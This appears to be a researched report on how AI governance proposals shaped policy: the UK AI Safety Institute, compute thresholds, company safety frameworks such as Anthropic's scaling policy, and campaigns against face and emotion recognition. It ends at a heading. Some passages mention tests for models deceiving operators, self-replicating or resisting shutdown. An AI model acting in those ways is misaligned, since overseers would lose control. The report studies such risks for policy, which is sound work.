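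The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The 2021 proposal had a similar purpose, but its design differed in several ways.

| | Proposal of 2021 | UK institute of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Government sets the aims and keeps the core tools; outsiders may do some of the work | A state body with its own evaluators and outside partners |
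| Subject | AI products, research trends, adoption, harms and national competitiveness | The most advanced AI systems |
| Main tests | Bias, robustness and progress on standard benchmarks | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of human control |
| Access | Mostly what an ordinary customer could get | Voluntary access from developers, including before release |
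| Use of results | Checking compliance, ranking products, directing funds, early warning | Informing policy and early warning; the institute is not a regulator and does not certify systems as safe |

The institute thus got deeper access than Whittlestone and Clark had requested, but to a much smaller part of the field. They had advised governments not to seek privileged access to companies' internal information, though they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats. By November 2023, nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The institute's agreements barred companies from using its test questions to develop later models, according to evidence in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). In 2024 the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release,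 which turned this part of the proposal from a formal commitment into regular practice.

Clark's later plan, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023), resembles the institute more closely. Its top priority was access to leading models, followed by tests for misuse and for models that do not behave as intended, then research on wider effects on society, and finally grants. Clark thought 15 to 20 people could do the work and that most should be engineers and researchers, because a government team without technical skills would depend on industry for its opinions. Clark published the plan in July 2023, when the taskforce already existed and leading developers had promised it access to their models, so some of the resemblance may reflect plans already under way. Clark's employer also stood to be one of the companies tested, though Clark wrote in a personal capacity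 and warned that companies might capture their regulators.

### How much the 2021 paper contributed

A few people connect the paper to the institute, above all Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Whittlestone and Clark thanked him for discussions and feedback on drafts, and he interviewed them both about the paper on a podcast in 2021. In spring 2023 he helped to design the taskforce, according to TIME. That summer he became one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit, a role he confirmed to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He was also vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.

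Whittlestone had meanwhile joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. TIME reported in 2023 that she spent much of her time advising UK officials on AI policy. She also contributed to a proposal for AI companies to share information with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, according to GovAI's page on her.

The institute can probably be attributed to the paper, because the paper's recommendation and the institute have a similar purpose, and one of the institute's designers had read a draft. But the government's account of the institute's mission and functions does not mention the paper, and there is no evidence that Whittlestone or Clark took part in the decision to create the institute.

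The obvious rival explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the founding document. Clifford also cited ChatGPT when he explained the summit's timing to MPs, along with GPT-4 and the more expensive models expected in 2024. Whittlestone and Clark's paper had been public for more than a year before ChatGPT, and in that time no government had created a body like the institute. The form also had another source, since Clifford and his colleagues modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

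Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council, a group of experts that advised the UK government, sent ministers a memo urging them to build national capability in large language models. Its follow-up briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), listed seven functions for that capability. The first was rigorous testing, and others included helping British companies to grow, encouraging the public sector to use AI and securing advanced models for national security. Tabitha Goldstaub, who helped to write the briefing, had also commented on drafts of Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper, so this rival source is not fully independent of it.

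ChatGPT is therefore probably why Britain created some kind of AI body in 2023, but it does not explain why that body concentrated on testing for dangerous capabilities. A taskforce with the AI Council's seven functions could have spent its money on a British language model or on support for companies. People who had been arguing for public testing, including Whittlestone and Clark, were well placed to influence the choice. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also set out ways for the government to monitor AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, attributes the new rules on advanced AI in general to governments' "profound national security concerns".

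### Two papers from 2023

Two papers published while Britain was setting up the taskforce were more specific about what governments should test and require. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in software, and whether it would do so, for example by pursuing goals its users did not give it or by resisting shutdown. A developer would test smaller models before a large training run, repeat the tests during training, and test the finished model before and after release. If the results were worrying, the developer could delay training, change its methods or keep the model private.

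In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for binding rules. They warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that a model can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. Rules limited to particular uses, such as medicine or policing, would in their view miss these problems. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, find out what developers were doing, and enforce the standards.

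| Request | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | | |
| Research dangerous-capability tests and adopt policies for acting on the results | Developers | The leading companies publish safety frameworks and test results |
| Track dangerous capabilities, with a formal reporting process | Governments | Public bodies test models by agreement; some laws require reports |
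| Require external audits | Governments | An Illinois law will do so from 2028 |
| Build the tests into rules on release | Governments | EU law requires testing of the most capable models, but developers need no permission to release them |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | | |
| Develop safety standards with a wide range of experts | Governments | The EU's 2025 Code of Practice |
| Require registration or reporting, and protect whistleblowers | Governments | A US order in 2023, since revoked; EU and state laws |
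| Give an authority power to punish violations | Governments | The European Commission and some US states can seek or impose fines |
| License the release, and perhaps the training, of the riskiest models | Governments | No such licence in the EU or the United States |

There is good evidence that Shevlane's team influenced the British institute's tests. The paper's co-authors included Whittlestone, Clark, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested AI models. In September 2023 a minister told the UK Parliament that Bengio and Christiano had joined the board that would "guide and shape" the taskforce's work. Two months later, the institute's plan included tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, manipulation, deception of human operators and self-replication, all of which appear in the paper. Under the definition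 used here, attribution is documented for the choice of tests but not for the creation of the taskforce, which the government had announced before the paper came out.

Jade Leung, another co-author of both 2023 papers, later became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She succeeded Clifford, who held the post for the first half of 2025, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister's AI adviser*.

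### Licensing

A licence lets a government stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone, whereas a fine comes afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues described two kinds. A licence to release a model would work roughly like drug approval, which requires proper testing before a company can sell a new drug. A licence to train a model would cover those that someone might steal before release or that a company might use only internally. They compared this to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States.

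"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) supported licensing only for the highest-risk models, and only if other measures seemed inadequate. It did not recommend immediate licensing, which it said could be excessive for the systems of 2023, so a government that declined to introduce licences was not necessarily rejecting its advice. In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models, but Congress did not enact their framework.

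China has come closest to what *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes, by requiring many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment before launch. But the government published a draft of those rules in April 2023, three months before the paper, and much of their purpose is to control what chatbots can say.

The paper itself contains some of the likely reasons licensing failed. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences could concentrate power in the companies that obtained them, that industry could capture the regulator, and that a government could abuse its power to block models. The worry about large companies was especially awkward because some of the group worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. Licensing also needs a test that a model can pass or fail, and in 2023 no reliable test existed. Developers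 can report imperfect results, but a licensing authority would have to use those results to decide whether each model was safe enough.

### Counting operations

Regulators need to identify which models all these rules cover. They cannot test a model's abilities before it exists, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested using the amount of computation used to train it. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and developers plan the amount in advance because it is expensive. A compute threshold is therefore easy to apply and spares small companies and universities.

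A common estimate multiplies three numbers: the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts), the tokens in its training data (words or parts of words), and six. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two for making a prediction and four for working out how to improve it. For a model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens, the calculation is:

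6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations exceeds both thresholds now in use, 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in American states. Training the same model on a tenth of the data would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds only the EU's threshold. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count when calculating the total.

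| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with extra duties for companies with high revenue | In force since January 2026 |
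| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with a revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |

"Frontier AI Regulation" (Anderljung et al., July 2023) may have been the first paper to propose 10²⁶ operations as a regulatory threshold, which it gave as an example. Three months later, President Biden's executive order required developers to report to the government on models above that threshold. The order's figure probably came from the paper, since employees of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft co-wrote it and all three companies were negotiating voluntary safety commitments with the White House that summer. The evidence is not strong, however, because outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which made 10²⁶ an obvious choice as the next power of ten and a convenient way to exempt existing models. SB 1047 matches the paper more distinctively. The paper estimated that 10²⁶ operations would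 cost around $100 million or more, and the bill combined the same two figures.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is lower than the US one and covered GPT-4 from the start, which reflects a different choice about which models to regulate. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, and the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. It is unclear who first proposed the figure. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes similar recommendations, but the similarity doesn't show that the EU took them from the paper.

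Anderljung and colleagues also warned that any fixed threshold would become outdated. Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. The researchers suggested lowering the threshold automatically, using a formula based on how new models performed in standard tests. None of the five measures in the table did so. The EU instead lets the Commission change the threshold or designate individual models below it, which addresses the same problem but depends on officials noticing it in time.

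### New names and narrower missions

The US federal reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. California later adopted the same threshold for its own law.

The testing bodies continued after the political changes of 2025, but with different names and priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias was the subject of Whittlestone and Clark's most detailed example. Dropping it also narrowed the government's definition of safety, since Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that bias counted as a safety risk. The institute continued its work on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and added a team on criminal misuse.

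In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "Safety" from the title. The centre kept its task of testing models for national security risks under voluntary agreements. Its new duties included opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies, and assessing foreign AI systems and how widely people were adopting them. Whittlestone and Clark had recommended comparing countries in much this way, but there is no sign that the department took the idea from them.

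By 2026 the British institute was testing models and funding outside research, including the Alignment Project. But testing by agreement still lets companies decide what to share. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* repeated the call for governments to track AI capabilities, this time through compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware. It warned that otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

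## Company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which safeguards its models require if they have dangerous capabilities. A government institute that tests a model by agreement can warn the developer that the model is dangerous, but it cannot make the developer act. The template for these frameworks is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 proposal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals.

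### Limits set in advance

METR asked developers to state which capabilities their current safeguards could handle, and at what point they would stop "scaling", or making their systems more capable. A good policy would have five components:

- Limits: the signs of dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue.
- Protections: the safeguards a developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
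- Evaluation: procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: a readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and the developer cannot improve its protections quickly.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word, and to stop it from changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model can guide a would-be terrorist with little expertise through the laboratory work, the developer must prevent anyone from getting this help from the model. It must also prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), since a thief could run the model without any restrictions. If users can still get the help, the developer must not deploy the model, even internally. If the weights are not safe from theft, the developer must secure them as well as it can and build no further models with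 such abilities until its security is good enough.

METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought such worries premature. The two groups did not have to agree on how dangerous AI was, because the decision to stop would depend on test results. The approach requires good tests, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new. A test could miss a real danger or keep raising false alarms.

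METR's proposal also included an escape clause, because a careful developer that paused might fall behind careless ones. The clause let a developer continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably risky and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

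### How the idea spread

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. METR had been consulting several parties beforehand, and Anthropic's announcement credited METR with originating the approach.

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed among its own policy's successes that both companies had followed "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months. METR probably influenced OpenAI, because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for the company before the model's release. Google DeepMind also had its own source in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which its researchers had co-written. Four months before METR's proposal, that paper asked developers to adopt policies for acting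 on test results.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a commercial reason why companies copy each other's safety practices. He says that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He gives no example involving safety frameworks. As Anthropic's chief executive, he also stands to benefit if readers believe that Anthropic improves its competitors' behaviour.

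In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's first comparison of published frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. The December 2025 update, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve. At least eight of the 20 companies therefore had no framework ten months after the deadline.

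### What the twelve frameworks contain

The table matches METR's five original components with the elements it later looked for in the twelve frameworks.

| Original component | Element in the frameworks | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Evaluation | A timetable for tests | 9 |
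| Evaluation | Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Accountability | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies adopted the elements of the proposal that leave them the most discretion, such as a process for changing the policy. Fewer adopted the elements that could stop a project. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI left out the proposal's most demanding element, setting conditions for halting development.

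Some frameworks include an element only in a weak form. xAI's describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Cohere's deals mainly with harms such as malware and discrimination, whereas METR was concerned with catastrophes. OpenAI's is closer to the original idea. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical".

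These counts cover what companies wrote, so they are evidence of formal commitments rather than regular practice. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite, which made the company's promise to halt development depend on what competitors do.

### What experts wanted and what companies can document

In May 2023, before any of these frameworks existed, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They asked 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil-society groups about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Fifty-one experts replied, and on average they agreed with all 50 practices. Ninety-eight percent agreed with each of these five: assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party model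 audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red-teaming. The 50 practices also included pausing the training of dangerous models.

Such broad agreement is weak evidence of priorities, because the experts did not have to choose between practices or pay for any of them. Companies have adopted these practices more selectively. Red-teaming is now routine, and all twelve frameworks provide for safeguards on deployed models, but third-party audits have not become standard.

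*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of whether companies keep their safety promises. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models or runs a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own publications up to the end of 2024.

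The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. The weakest area was security for model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also develop few models and so have few weights to protect. A company could also score well without having kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues relied on what companies said about themselves. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have been red-teaming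 its models anyway. Partly to make such changes visible, the researchers recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment within a set period after signing, such as six months.

### What Anthropic's policy achieved

Anthropic's policy offers better evidence of what a framework can do, because the company has described its effects in some detail. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that this risk was low, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. They included classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

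Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop and pitch its proposal, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, because the work involved many departments with other priorities and a public goal gave them a reason to co-operate. This is an insider's judgement, but it is specific, and Karnofsky also doubts whether the result was worth all the effort.

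Anthropic had already loosened some of its rules. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) lists the delay among several small failures to follow the first version and explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In May 2025 the company also removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the weights. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied it.

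### The third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
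| Training and deploying dangerous models | Only with safeguards that keep risk acceptable, whatever competitors do | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic must have them once a model crosses a threshold | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry and sets itself a less demanding plan |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
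| Safety goals | No separate roadmap | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Published analysis | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review | Expert input on Anthropic's assessments | Public review if a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions |
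| Internal oversight | A responsible officer and channels for reporting breaches | Kept |

Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. But Anthropic's policy does not require a delay if the company is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when companies have the strongest incentive to take risks.

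Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace. It also says that test results were ambiguous. Nine months after introducing the ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high, which made it hard to persuade governments to act. Anthropic adds that federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

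Karnofsky adds that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. Such pressure is a serious problem for any framework in which the developer judges its own models. Instead of dropping the requirement, Anthropic could have kept it and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

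Accounts differ on what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky refers to "implied" commitments and points out that the company could always revise its policy, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, describes a commitment to pause. The documents support this reading, since Anthropic itself writes in Version 3.0 that the earlier policy committed it to acceptable risk levels regardless of what other developers did.

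METR's escape clause contained much of the argument Anthropic later made about competitors, but Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of invoking such a clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old text until Anthropic had to invoke the clause, but decided against it. Announcing that the clause was being invoked would probably have caused little alarm, and other companies might have concluded that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. The new policy keeps some of the clause's openness by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

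### The first months under the new policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Another required that at least 200 employees receive a fully unredacted Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

Anthropic also changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model set that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet it. So would a doubling in the rate of AI progress that Anthropic observes or expects, if automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is:

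3 × 3 = 9 times in one year

9 × 9 = 81 times in two years

A doubled rate would therefore mean an 81-fold gain in a single year.

On 5 November 2026 METR published the kind of outside review that the new policy had introduced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers cannot fully check that conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

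Five days later Anthropic told investors that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Karnofsky says the old policy would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down if a model crossed the comparable threshold. The new policy does not automatically require either.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 percent, so investors evidently did not regard a short delay as a disaster. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy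 like this. Six weeks may not count as significant, and Anthropic was free to choose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic's roadmap goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, and the company itself judged whether it had met that goal.

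### Whether frameworks displaced stronger measures

Critics worried from the beginning that voluntary frameworks would replace stricter measures. A government may see less need for a law if companies already have detailed safety policies, and a company that promises to stop later can point to that promise when people want it to stop now. In October 2023, METR revised its proposal after readers worried that it would seem to present such policies as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate pause.

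METR replied that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future". It saw them as a first step that companies could take quickly, and as practice for later rules, because regulators could learn from companies' experience and hire the people who had implemented the policies.

California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so the frameworks do not seem to have prevented regulation altogether. But Karnofsky acknowledges that governments have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions, and attributes this to lawmakers finding it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, weak frameworks tend to produce weak laws, and Anthropic removed a precedent that a legislature might have copied by giving up its unconditional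 commitment.

Without the frameworks, governments might have passed stricter laws or none at all, and the federal government's turn towards competitiveness makes stricter laws hard to imagine in the United States. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's rewrite might lead regulators to dismiss the industry's safety recommendations as empty talk, or to conclude that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation.

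## Requests to stop, ban or share profits, 2018 to 2026

A company that publishes a safety framework chooses the conditions under which it would stop. Since 2018, researchers and campaigners have also asked for concessions that would be harder for companies to avoid, such as ending sales of a product, banning a use of AI, halting the largest training runs or giving away future profits. Most of the expensive requests failed, although European legislators did ban some products that businesses were already selling. One request that would have cost companies almost nothing at the time also failed.

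### Two tests of face analysis

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) explains that existing sets of test photographs could hide errors because about 80 percent or more of the people in them had lighter skin. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Annotators recorded each person's apparent gender, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type using a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

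| Share of people misclassified, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the photographs but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors. The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, which had good portraits and a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution, which could have explained the gap.

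*Gender Shades* mainly reports a result, so it is not a position paper, but in it Buolamwini and Gebru recommended that companies report accuracy for each subgroup and work to close the gaps. They did not ask anyone to stop selling face analysis.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Darker-skinned women misclassified | 2017 | August 2018 |
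|---|---|---|
| *Named in Gender Shades* | | |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| *Not named* | | |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. IBM acknowledged the study when it announced its update, so the audit's influence is documented in that case. The audit probably influenced the other two companies as well, since they had received their results before publication.

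Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates may also have been falling, which weakens the comparison with them. IBM's error rate in 2018 was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, so some of their improvement may not carry over to photographs less tidy than parliamentary portraits. Still, a fall of 18 to 30 percentage points in little over a year is large, and companies had shown no sign of fixing the problem before researchers published their findings.

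### The sales pauses of June 2020

Some people thought the police should not use face recognition at all, and better accuracy could not satisfy them because it also makes surveillance more effective. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its image-analysis service, to governments. After Amazon disputed Raji and Buolamwini's findings, dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the study in an open letter in spring 2019 and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, but Amazon continued to sell it.

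On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Three companies changed their policies between 8 and 11 June.

| Company | Announcement in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | It no longer offers general-purpose face recognition or analysis | In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometric system that includes face matching, which it called consistent with its 2020 policy |
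| Amazon | No police use of Rekognition's face recognition for one year | It extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | No sales of face recognition to US police until a federal law regulates it | In 2024 it added a similar ban to the terms of its OpenAI service |

The pauses lasted longer than the year Amazon first announced, but they are narrow. In January 2024 a US government inventory showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition, though not necessarily to match faces. Police departments could also still buy face recognition from specialist companies such as Clearview AI, which would have lost much of their business if they had paused sales too. By contrast, IBM was a minor supplier, and Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to US police.

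The protests explain the timing much better than the papers do. *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years, and Amazon had already rejected the researchers' explicit request. IBM announced its decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice and police reform. Attribution of the pauses to either the studies or the 2019 letter is therefore only parallel. But protests against police violence do not alone explain why companies responded by withdrawing face recognition. Researchers and civil-rights groups had spent two years connecting the technology with racial injustice, so withdrawing it was an available gesture when companies wanted to make one in June 2020. That influence would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense.

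### Emotion recognition

Some companies sell software that claims to infer people's feelings from their faces or voices. In its December 2019 annual report, the AI Now Institute asked regulators to ban the use of this software in "important decisions that impact people's lives", and asked companies to stop deploying it until regulators did so. It argued mainly that the science was unsound. A large review that year, led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, had found that people do not reliably scowl when angry or smile when happy, so even a perfect record of someone's expression would be weak evidence of their feelings.

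The EU's AI Act has banned some of these uses since February 2025. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

| Use of emotion recognition | AI Now's request | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to hire | Ban | Ban |
| Watching staff or pupils when no decision depends on it | Not covered | Ban |
| Judging students' performance | Ban | Ban |
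| Setting insurance prices | Ban | Legal, as a high-risk use |
| Assessing patients' pain | Ban | Legal, because pain does not count as an emotion |
| Questioning suspects or travellers | Ban if the decision is important | Legal, as a high-risk use |

The Act is narrower than AI Now's request because it limits the ban to workplaces and educational institutions. Within those places it is broader, since an employer may not use the software even if no decision depends on the results. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission interprets this narrowly in its guidance, so an employer cannot use it to justify general monitoring of stress. The definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it excludes software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails. A call centre may also use software to detect anger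 in customers' voices, but not in those of its own staff.

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained no such ban. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, but only the workplace and education bans survived negotiations with national governments. The Act's introduction raises the same scientific doubts as AI Now but does not name it, and European data protection authorities had also called for a ban in 2021. The attribution to AI Now's report is therefore classed as parallel.

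AI Now is more likely to have influenced Microsoft, which announced in June 2022 that it would remove emotion inference from its public face-analysis service. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now who helped write its 2019 report, also worked at Microsoft's research division, so AI Now probably did influence the decision. Microsoft kept the feature in an app for blind people, where errors are unlikely to affect anyone's employment.

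### The six-month pause

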